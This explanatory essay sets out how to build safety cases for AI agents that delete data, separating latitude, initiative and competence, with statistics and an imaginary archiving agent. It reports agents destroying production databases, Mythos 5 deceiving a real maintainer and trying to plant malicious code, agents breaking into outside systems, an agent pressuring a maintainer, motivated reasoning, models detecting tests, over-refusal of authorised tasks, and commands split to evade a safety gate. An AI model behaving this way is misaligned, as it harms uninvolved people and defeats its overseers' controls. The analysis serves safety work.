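*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The first number, *d′*, shows how well the agent's deletions distinguish the two kinds of table. The second, *c*, shows how reluctant it is to delete at all. Here are some invented results.

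| Agent | Leftovers deleted | Needed tables deleted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Same model, told to ask when in doubt | 60% | 6% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Better model, original instructions | 95% | 18% | 2.6 | −0.4 |

The new sentence cut the number of needed tables lost by four-fifths because the agent deleted less. The agent was no better at distinguishing needed tables from leftovers. The better model deleted just as readily but made fewer mistakes. It still lost three times as many needed tables as the old model with the cautious instructions, so upgrading the model alone would have been the less effective remedy, at least for this loss.

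To see how well the agent copes with unfamiliar tables, the testers would calculate *d′* separately for familiar and unfamiliar ones. A much lower *d′* on the unfamiliar tables would mean that the agent's judgement depends on having seen similar tables before. The testers could then compare *c* between the two groups to see whether the agent becomes more cautious when its judgement gets worse, as a company would want. If *d′* rises after the instructions change, perhaps because an agent told to ask also opens more files before deciding, the change has affected the agent's competence as well as its willingness.

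The formulas assume that the agent's evidence about each kind of table follows a normal curve with the same spread, which may not be true. They also cannot be used if the agent deletes all or none of a group. The testers can check the results against the copies in which they asked for the agent's opinion. If the agent correctly says a table is needed but deletes it in the other copy, better judgement is unlikely to help.

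The hardest part is finding tables that are truly unfamiliar, because any that the agent's developers invent will reflect what they already expected. Somebody outside the team should choose them. The company's old databases are a good source, since most contain tables that puzzled an administrator until somebody remembered what they were for.

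## What goes wrong when the two are confused

Real agents have caused losses like the one the archiving agent's owner fears. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a deployment. In 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the live database of the software company PocketOS during a migration, along with a backup on the same storage volume. Qu and colleagues cite both as examples of the damage overeager actions can cause.

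Both agents had too much latitude, because each could destroy live data. At PocketOS the agent could also destroy the backup that should have made the mistake reversible. The losses alone don't show whether initiative or competence also failed. To determine that, an investigator would need to know what the user had forbidden and what the agent thought the data was. Keeping the backup out of the agent's reach would have helped either way.

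When people confuse freedom to act with competence and use evidence about one to support a claim about the other, they can make such losses more likely well before they happen.

### Wide permissions for a capable model

An administrator who sees a model finish very hard tasks may trust it with more of the database. But capability tests are weak evidence of judgement in unfamiliar situations, so this may be what Bradshaw and colleagues called over-trust. The persistence that helps an agent get past obstacles in a test can also help it get past deliberate limits.

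In July 2026, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, was testing how well seven models could break into simulated networks. It had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

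AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI explains that the need for such an instruction had not been clear for models with alignment training (training to act as their developers intend). It was therefore relying on the models' restraint to limit how they used a great deal of latitude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs.

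Greater capability did not bring greater restraint in AISI's later tests either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target and a history of failed attempts. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 1% or less for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A capability score would not have predicted both the rise and the fall. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

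Capable agents can also exceed the freedom to act that they are given. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during an evaluation.

Permissions can be dangerous even when they allow nothing as drastic as deletion. Anthropic describes a case outside testing involving OpenClaw, a scaffold that gives agents broad permissions for personal use. After a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Testing how well the agent wrote code would not have revealed this risk.

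### A clean record under tight limits

An agent's good record is evidence about its judgement only for occasions when it could have gone wrong. If the archiving agent's account can't delete undocumented tables, a year without wrongly deleting one shows that the block works, but it isn't evidence about the agent's judgement.

The same can happen without a block if difficult cases are rare. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the agent meets only two undocumented tables that the company needs, so only those two cases test how it handles them. If it would delete 5% of such tables, its chance of a perfect record is 0.95², or about 90%. A much worse agent that would delete half of them still has a 25% chance.

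AISI reports no clear indication that models have behaved in this way outside testing. This is good news for users of the released products, but most of those products have filters that block prohibited hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that the safeguards on its released model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately. The clean record is therefore partly due to the filters, and it is not evidence of how a model behaves without them, which is how some of Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5.

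People who step in to prevent harm can hide an agent's faults, just as filters can. A log that listed only confirmed harm would show nothing wrong in any of AISI's 122 runs, although AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The company with the archiving agent could avoid this error by recording every deletion that its block or its administrator refuses. If the block stops twelve separate attempts to delete tables the company needs, the company learns a lot about the agent's judgement without losing any data.

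### Inability claims that outlast their conditions

A claim that an agent can't cause some harm applies to a particular model with particular tools and a particular computing budget. Adding a tool may make the claim false even if the model stays the same, and the existing test results in the safety case won't reveal the problem. A larger budget can also make the claim false, since AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use in a test changes its measured capability.

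AISI made a related mistake by leaving access unchanged as models became more capable. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

Anthropic's own models were involved in four other incidents where the conditions were not what people thought. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests and that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

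Anthropic now asks its partners to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). A statement of fact stops being true when somebody connects a cable or adds a tool, and the agent then has no rule to follow. Anthropic suspects that the false statement also gave Claude a reason to doubt that the systems it found were real. Similarly, if the archiving agent's instructions say only that it *cannot* delete undocumented tables, an administrator who later widens its rights removes the only limit. An instruction that it *must not* delete them would still apply, though the model might break it.

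### Passivity counted as safety

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 delivered malicious code in the 100 simulated challenges, so they look equally safe if only their scores are compared. Järviniemi and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning to find out why. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A new tool could remove such an obstacle, so GPT-5.5's score is closer to evidence of inability than of restraint. Like any other claim of inability, it may not hold when conditions change.

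The models gave these reasons themselves, and nobody has a dependable way to check them. Opus 5.5's score of zero is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. Opus 5.5 may hold back everywhere, or mainly when it suspects a test.

An agent can also do harm by stopping without undoing what it has already done. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident, they ran ten models from a point where the agent had already taken action against the maintainer. The models continued the attack in 42% of runs. In the other runs, they typically left the earlier action in place. Someone who counted only new attacks would have scored those runs as safe.

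The company should therefore not give its archiving agent full marks for stopping halfway through a table unless the agent also tells the administrator.

### Repairing the wrong property

After an incident, people naturally fix whatever is easiest to see. AISI restricted internet access, introduced monitoring that can stop a run, and added checks that each task has a permitted solution. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to think there was no permitted solution, though it also overstepped in runs without that mistake. AISI's repairs mostly reduce latitude, and they are worth having whatever the cause. But Anthropic points out that containment and monitoring don't address why a model acted as it did, and AISI (2026) investigated that separately.

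#### Whether better information would have helped

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, which looks like a failure of competence. If that were the whole explanation, giving the model better information would fix the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this with a design similar to the one suggested earlier for the archiving agent.

During a long run, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers made copies of the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, and added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue working from some copies, with simulated responses to its actions, and questioned it in others.

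Once the summary contained about four of the statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on working instead, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. Of the six other models in the main comparison, all but Opus 5.5 also often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that the attack would hurt real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

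A model can judge a situation correctly in an interview and still act as if it had judged it wrongly. AISI's researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over better to answering direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They also think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers' projects contain such files too. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

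Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

The record doesn't show whether Mythos 5 disregarded what it had correctly worked out or reached a different conclusion while working. Disregarding it would be a failure of initiative. Reaching a different conclusion would be partly a failure of competence, since competence under uncertainty includes acting well, not just answering well. In both cases more facts were the wrong fix, and a safety case based on the model's answers to questions would have overestimated how well the model behaves.

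#### What did change the model's conduct

Explicitly telling the model not to attack worked much better than giving it facts. When the researchers added a section with this instruction to the summary, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Anthropic found in its own replays that timing also mattered. The table combines AISI's results with Anthropic's figures as reported in Bot Mutiny.

| Who ran the replay, and from where | What they added | Runs in which Mythos 5 began or continued the attack |
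|---|---|---|
| AISI, just before the malicious submission | 16 statements that the target was real and uninvolved | 25 of 25 |
| AISI, the same point | The 16 statements and an order not to attack | 3 of 25 |
| Anthropic, early in the run | Nothing | 83% |
| Anthropic, early in the run | A note in the model's own reasoning that real people might be harmed | 13% |
| Anthropic, mid-attack or later | Nothing | 98% |
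| Anthropic, mid-attack or later | Signs that the developers were real | 95% |

Anthropic suggests that "momentum" builds up during an attack, so that a consideration that would have prevented it at the start has little effect later. This may explain why AISI's 16 statements had no effect, since AISI added them when the attack was well under way. But AISI changed the summary, while Anthropic changed the model's reasoning, so timing may not be the only cause. If timing is the main cause, a scaffold should make an agent reconsider before its first step outside the task, because a reminder halfway through will probably come too late.

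Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen a model deceive real people in this way, either in an incident or in its own tests. It judged the overreach somewhat less severe than in one of its earlier incidents, because the model had tried permitted methods first and the faulty instructions had made it very difficult to succeed with them.

Anthropic looks for the cause in training. Some of its training tasks can be solved only by cheating, or accidentally reward it. To test the effect of these tasks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to a greater degree than before the training. This supports fixing the tasks, although Anthropic doesn't think they are the only cause.

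Monitoring can also be the wrong fix if the monitor relies on the agent's explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's incidents, a monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Claude Code's approval program avoids this weakness because it never receives the agent's explanations.

### What incidents can't show

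The incidents at Replit and PocketOS show that such losses can happen, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the deployments and migrations that similar agents completed without trouble.

Even when investigators count incidents, the rate they get depends on which runs they include. Anthropic found its first three incidents among about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, or one in 47,000. That search missed a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four and no others as serious, which is about one in 120 million. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs at AISI, or 21%. AISI counted a wider range of actions, but its rate was higher mainly because its runs combined a very hard task, open internet access and no filters, while in most of the 481 million transcripts the model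 had little opportunity to do anything similar. None of these figures is a good estimate of how often an archiving agent would overstep in a company's database.

Incidents also come to light because something went badly wrong, which makes the two properties look more closely connected than they are. Suppose an agent meets 10,000 undocumented tables. It goes ahead without asking on 1,000 of them and, independently, misjudges 1,000, and the company loses data only when both happen with the same table. There would be about 100 losses, and every incident report would describe an agent that was both rash and wrong. The reports would leave out the 900 or so cases in which the agent was rash but happened to be right, even though these are the best warning of what it might do next.

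## A safety case with separate claims, worked through

Incident reports describe only the tables where an agent was both rash and wrong. The company with the archiving agent has to write its safety case before anything has gone wrong, so it must estimate how often the agent will be both rash and wrong. It can make separate claims about freedom to act and competence, but it also needs a claim about how the two combine.

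The company starts from one hazard, the unrecoverable loss of records. Suppose it wants to run the agent for six months, during which the agent will identify about 500 tables for removal. The objective is a chance below 5% that the agent will permanently destroy a needed table in that time. (All the company's figures in this section are imaginary.) Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the case, an independent reviewer checks it, and somebody else makes the decision. Here those could be the database team, an outside auditor and the head of operations.

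Each of the 500 tables is one task. The agent either removes the table without asking or asks an administrator first, and a removal is wrong if the company needed the table. A task is *familiar* if its table is documented and of a kind that the company used in its trials. Familiar tasks form the operating domain, and all other tasks are *novel*.

### Five claims about the agent

| Claim | Evidence | What voids it |
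|---|---|---|
| **Latitude:** the agent cannot remove anything outside the customer database, reach the backups or widen its own rights | The settings, and failed attempts to get round them on a copy of the database | A new tool, permission or model |
| **Initiative:** the agent asks before removing a table that has no description or that the request does not cover | Trials with the scaffold and instructions it will have in use | A new model, approval rule or set of instructions |
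| **Competence inside the operating domain:** when the agent removes a familiar table without asking, it is wrong at most 1% of the time | Trials on familiar tables whose purpose the testers know | A new model, or a new definition of an inactive customer |
| **Recognition:** the agent notices when a table is outside the operating domain | Trials on strange tables chosen by an outsider | A new model or a new kind of data |
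| **Interaction:** for the mix of tables the agent will meet, its wrong removals are rare enough to meet the objective | Results from the same trials for each kind of table, and logs of the real mix | Any change above, or a change in the mix |

A new model voids all five claims until the company has repeated the trials. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) say the cautious course after any repair to a program is to treat it as new and count only the failure-free running since the repair. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case is a little less strict. It includes a margin for the improvements that better prompts and scaffolds might bring within a year, and the developer needs a new case only when the system exceeds that margin. The company could build a similar margin into the latitude claim by having a stronger model than its own try to get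 around the limits.

#### Latitude

The evidence for latitude should concern what the agent can bring about. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes some useful measures, such as how many high-risk tools an agent can see and how many of them it can see without authorisation. But a list of tools can miss combinations of steps that look harmless individually but cause harm together.

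Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, tested this weakness in their own company's gate, a tool that checks each command before an agent runs it. They rewrote forbidden commands without changing their effect. The gate caught every command they had wrapped inside another or chained to a harmless one, but none of the three in which they had split downloading a program and running it into separate steps. The archiving agent might similarly rename an undocumented table so that it looked like a permitted one, then delete it. Taneja and Weber also admit that an agent able to run commands on the same machine could switch their gate off. The archiving agent's company should therefore put the agent's limits in the database itself, and its testers should try to destroy a protected table by any route they can find.

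#### Initiative

Tests of initiative need to include tables the agent may remove freely as well as tables it must ask about before removing. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) kept the workflow the same and separately varied how risky an action looked and whether the agent was authorised to take it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky.

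The company should also score initiative separately from success. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) does this with fixed rules that detect when an agent exceeds its authority and a language model that judges whether the agent completed the task. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) compared 24 combinations of scaffold and model settings and found no correlation between how often agents completed tasks and how often they exceeded their authority.

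#### Competence and recognition

The testers can measure competence and recognition together by running the test with paired copies proposed earlier and asking the agent whether the table resembles those in its instructions.

Suppose the agent removes 30% of novel tables without asking. The copies might show that it noticed nothing strange about 20% of the novel tables, and that it noticed something strange about another 10% but removed them anyway. Better documentation might help with the first group, but the second needs a firmer rule or a block outside the model.

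### How the claims combine

An *unreviewed error* is a wrong removal that the agent made without asking. The rate of unreviewed errors per task is

rate = Σ P(*x*) × P(*A* | *x*) × P(*W* | *A*, *x*),

where the sum runs over the contexts *x*, here familiar and novel. P(*x*) is the share of tasks in that context, P(*A* | *x*) is the chance that the agent acts unasked there, and P(*W* | *A*, *x*) is the chance that it is wrong when it does.

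Suppose 90% of tasks are familiar and 10% are novel, and the agent is wrong about 1% of familiar tables and 20% of novel ones, whether or not it asks for approval. The company is choosing between two approval rules. Under the *size rule*, the agent must ask before removing a large table. Customer tables are often large and odd leftover tables are usually small, so the agent asks about many familiar tables and few novel ones. Under the *description rule*, the agent must ask before removing a table that has no description.

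| | Size rule | Description rule |
|---|---|---|
| Acts unasked in familiar tasks | 50% | 90% |
| Acts unasked in novel tasks | 90% | 30% |
| Acts unasked on average | 54% | 84% |
| Average error rate over all tasks | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Product of the two averages | 1.57% | 2.44% |
| True rate of unreviewed error | 2.25% | 1.41% |

For the size rule, the true rate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 2.25%, but multiplying the averages gives only 1.57%. For the description rule, multiplying the averages gives too high a figure. Because the agent acts less often under the size rule, anyone who had only the averages would choose it, even though it is the worse of the two.

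The gap between the product and the true rate is the *covariance* of acting and being wrong, which measures whether the agent acts more freely in the contexts where it makes more mistakes. With two contexts it equals

P(familiar) × P(novel) × (difference in acting) × (difference in error).

For the size rule, the covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.19, which adds 0.68 percentage points to the product. For the description rule, the agent acts less often in novel tasks, so the difference in acting is −0.6 and the covariance subtracts 1.03 points.

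The correlation in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* can't fill this gap, because it compares different combinations of model and scaffold. Those with high completion rates were no more likely to overstep than others. The interaction claim is about whether a single agent acts most freely on the tables it understands least.

The company might try to avoid the problem by counting errors only among tables that the agent removed unasked. Under the size rule, 4.2% of those removals are wrong, and 54% × 4.2% gives the correct 2.25%. But under the description rule the figure is 1.7%, although the model and its judgement are the same. The company therefore can't use an error rate measured under one approval rule in a safety case for another. Separate claims about initiative and competence are sound only if the company measures both in the same contexts and combines them one context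 at a time.

#### An older use of the same sum

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) uses a sum of this kind for breast cancer screening, where software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a person decides whether to recall the patient. In its illustrative example, the person and software together miss 14.3% of cancers in easy cases and 60.5% in difficult ones. They would miss 23.5% overall in a trial where 20% of cases were difficult, but 18.9% in a clinic where only 10% were, even though neither the person nor the software had changed.

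Strigini and colleagues could predict the clinic's figure from the trial because they kept the contexts separate. The archiving company could do the same if it took over another firm and novel tables rose from 10% to 20% of its tasks. Unreviewed errors would rise to 4% under the size rule and 1.92% under the description rule. The company would need no new trials for this estimate if the acquired firm's tables were unfamiliar in the same ways as its own, but it would have to check that they were.

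### Approvals and backups

Unreviewed errors are only part of the risk, because the administrator may approve a wrong removal. Under the description rule, the agent asks about more of the tables it has misjudged, so the error rate depends more on the administrator's review. If the administrator approves half of the wrong removals, the total error rate is 2.58% under the size rule and 2.16% under the description rule. If the administrator approves everything, the rate is 2.9% under either rule.

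When the company slips in test requests for the administrator, as suggested earlier, it should include the agent's usual explanation. In Strigini and colleagues' example, readers missed 40% of difficult cancers when the software had marked them and 90% when it had not. A reader's accuracy without the software would be a poor guide to either figure. Strigini and colleagues also warn that readers may become complacent as they get used to the software.

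The objective concerns permanent loss, so the company must also know how many wrong removals it can reverse. Zheng and colleagues advise judging reversibility separately for each application. A change to a program's code is easy to undo if a version-control system keeps the old version, but a command to a chemical plant may not be.

Recovery also depends on context, because somebody will probably notice a missing customer table within days, but an obscure one may go unnoticed until its backup has expired. Suppose the company permanently loses 1% of the familiar tables removed by mistake and 10% of the novel ones. If the administrator still approves half of the wrong requests, the chance of at least one permanent loss in 500 tasks is 63% under the size rule and 50% under the description rule. Both are far above the 5% objective.

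If removed tables instead went to a holding area for a year, the share that nobody could restore might fall to 0.2% in both contexts. The chance of a permanent loss would then be 2.5% or 2.1%, depending on the approval rule, and both rules would meet the objective. The holding area reduces the risk much more than the better approval rule does, as a hazard-first analysis would probably have suggested. The safety case needs a sixth claim, that the company can restore what the agent removes, supported by evidence from practice restorations.

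### How many trials the claims need

Without the holding area, the company would need strong evidence about novel tables. It expects about 50 novel tasks in six months and can't restore 10% of the novel tables removed by mistake. If the agent wrongly removed 1% of novel tables, the expected number of permanent losses would be 50 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.05, so novel tables alone would use up almost all of the 5%.

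Suppose the company therefore wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent wrongly removes fewer than 1% of novel tables without asking. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of *n* trials without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

so the company needs 299 failure-free trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same number. If a tenth of tasks are novel, the agent would have to complete about 3,000 tasks to meet that many novel ones. At 1,000 tasks a year that would take three years, so the company would have to run the trials on a copy of the database and choose novel tables on purpose. The imaginary agent would not pass. Under the description rule it wrongly removes 6% of novel tables unasked, and has only about a 5% chance of getting through even 50 novel trials without a failure.

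Testing competence separately takes longer still, especially if the agent often asks before acting. To show that the agent is wrong about fewer than 1% of the novel tables it removes without asking, the company needs 299 such removals. If the agent removes 30% of novel tables without asking, that takes about 1,000 novel trials, or 10,000 ordinary tasks.

Stricter claims require many more trials. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 failure-free trials, and a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. A holding area reduces the number of trials the company needs because the objective then allows more mistakes. For example, showing a rate below 10% with 95% confidence takes only 29 failure-free trials.

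#### When the trials count

The formula assumes that the trials are *independent*, meaning that one result does not help predict another. Repeated runs on one table are not independent, so the calculated number is a minimum, as Taneja and Weber point out.

The trials must also be *representative*. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, testers have to select cases in the same proportions as they occur in real use. The measured failure rate may overstate the real one if an outsider chooses especially confusing tables, and will probably understate it if the testers choose tables that are easy to label.

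An agent's record under supervision is not representative either, because the reviewer may have stopped its mistakes. It is often too short as well. Taneja and Weber calculate that ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9% at 95% confidence. (This is an upper limit, and the chance that the next action fails may be much lower.)

Even a successful trial supports a fairly modest claim. If the agent wrongly removes 1% of novel tables, it has a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 50 novel tasks. Taneja and Weber would never allow an agent to take an irreversible action without review, however good its record. That policy doesn't follow from the statistics, since people who delete tables by hand make mistakes too, and a company may accept some risk from both people and agents. But it is a sensible default when the company can easily make the action reversible.

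Kaur suggests learning more from fewer trials by finding tests that an unsafe system usually fails and a safe one usually passes. The archiving company might use a protected table that looks exactly like an old backup. If an unsafe agent failed the test 90% of the time and a safe one 10%, one pass would favour "safe" by nine to one, and two independent passes by 81 to one. Kaur chose these percentages only as an illustration, and the real ones are hard to know. Such a test also doesn't show how often either agent would fail on the company's real tables.

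### Confidence in the whole argument

A safety case can contain good evidence for every claim and still leave considerable doubt about the conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of an argument about cyberattacks, based on Goemans and colleagues' template. The conclusion was that a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its AI offline within seven days. It depended on three pieces of evidence and four assumptions connecting them to the conclusion. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the developer would have to be about 99.3% sure of each of the seven, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues think such certainty would be very hard to reach, especially about future events.

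Suppose the archiving company is 95% sure of each of its six claims. Multiplying these gives a chance of 0.95⁶, or about 74%, that all six are true. A more cautious method adds up the six 5% doubts and subtracts them from 1, giving 1 − 6 × 0.05, or 70%. Barrett and colleagues say both methods assume the claims are independent, but the 70% is a minimum however the doubts are related. These figures measure how sure the company is of its argument, while the 5% in the objective is the chance of a loss if the argument is right.

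The company's doubts about its claims of initiative, competence and recognition are not independent, because all three claims rest on the same trials. If the copy of the database left out one department's tables, all three could be wrong together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that when failures of an agent's components tend to coincide, assuming independence overstates the chance that at least one fails but understates the chance that two safeguards fail together. By the same reasoning, the company's argument may have more than a 74% chance of being entirely right, but may also be more likely to fail in several places at once. Some evidence should therefore come from different people and a different copy of the data.

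Splitting one vague claim into three precise ones also lowers the calculated confidence, even if it improves the argument. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases. Thirteen had negative views of putting numbers on confidence, and one had a positive view. The developers of the method Barrett and colleagues used say its results are best for comparing arguments or deciding where to do more work. The company could use the results to choose between another month of trials and another practice restoration, but it should not present "74%" to its head of operations as a measurement.

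#### Novelty that nobody anticipated

The sum over contexts includes only those the company has thought of. If 1% of tasks belonged to another context, in which tables look familiar but aren't, and the agent always wrongly removed them, that would add one percentage point to the rate of unreviewed error, which was 1.41% under the description rule. A few hundred representative trials would probably include some of these tables if they already exist, but more trials on today's database won't reveal tables that don't exist yet because a lawsuit hasn't begun or the company hasn't bought another firm.

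Barrett and colleagues propose the term *contextual doubt* for uncertainty that comes from outside the system, and connect it with the limits of the operating domain. Developers usually respond by monitoring the system in use, but Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can't be confident of detecting a problem when nobody knows what it will look like. A company can't calculate that risk well either. They suggest emphasizing resilience more, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from whatever happens.

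The company can protect some unfamiliar tables by listing the kinds it has tested, letting the agent remove only those without asking, and having the database block any other removal the agent attempts without asking. The agent's ability to recognize unfamiliar tables then matters less, but the database would still let it remove one that resembles a listed kind. The holding area protects against more mistakes, because an administrator can restore a table without having predicted why the company would need it. It fails if nobody discovers the need within a year, as could happen with records for a lawsuit that starts later.
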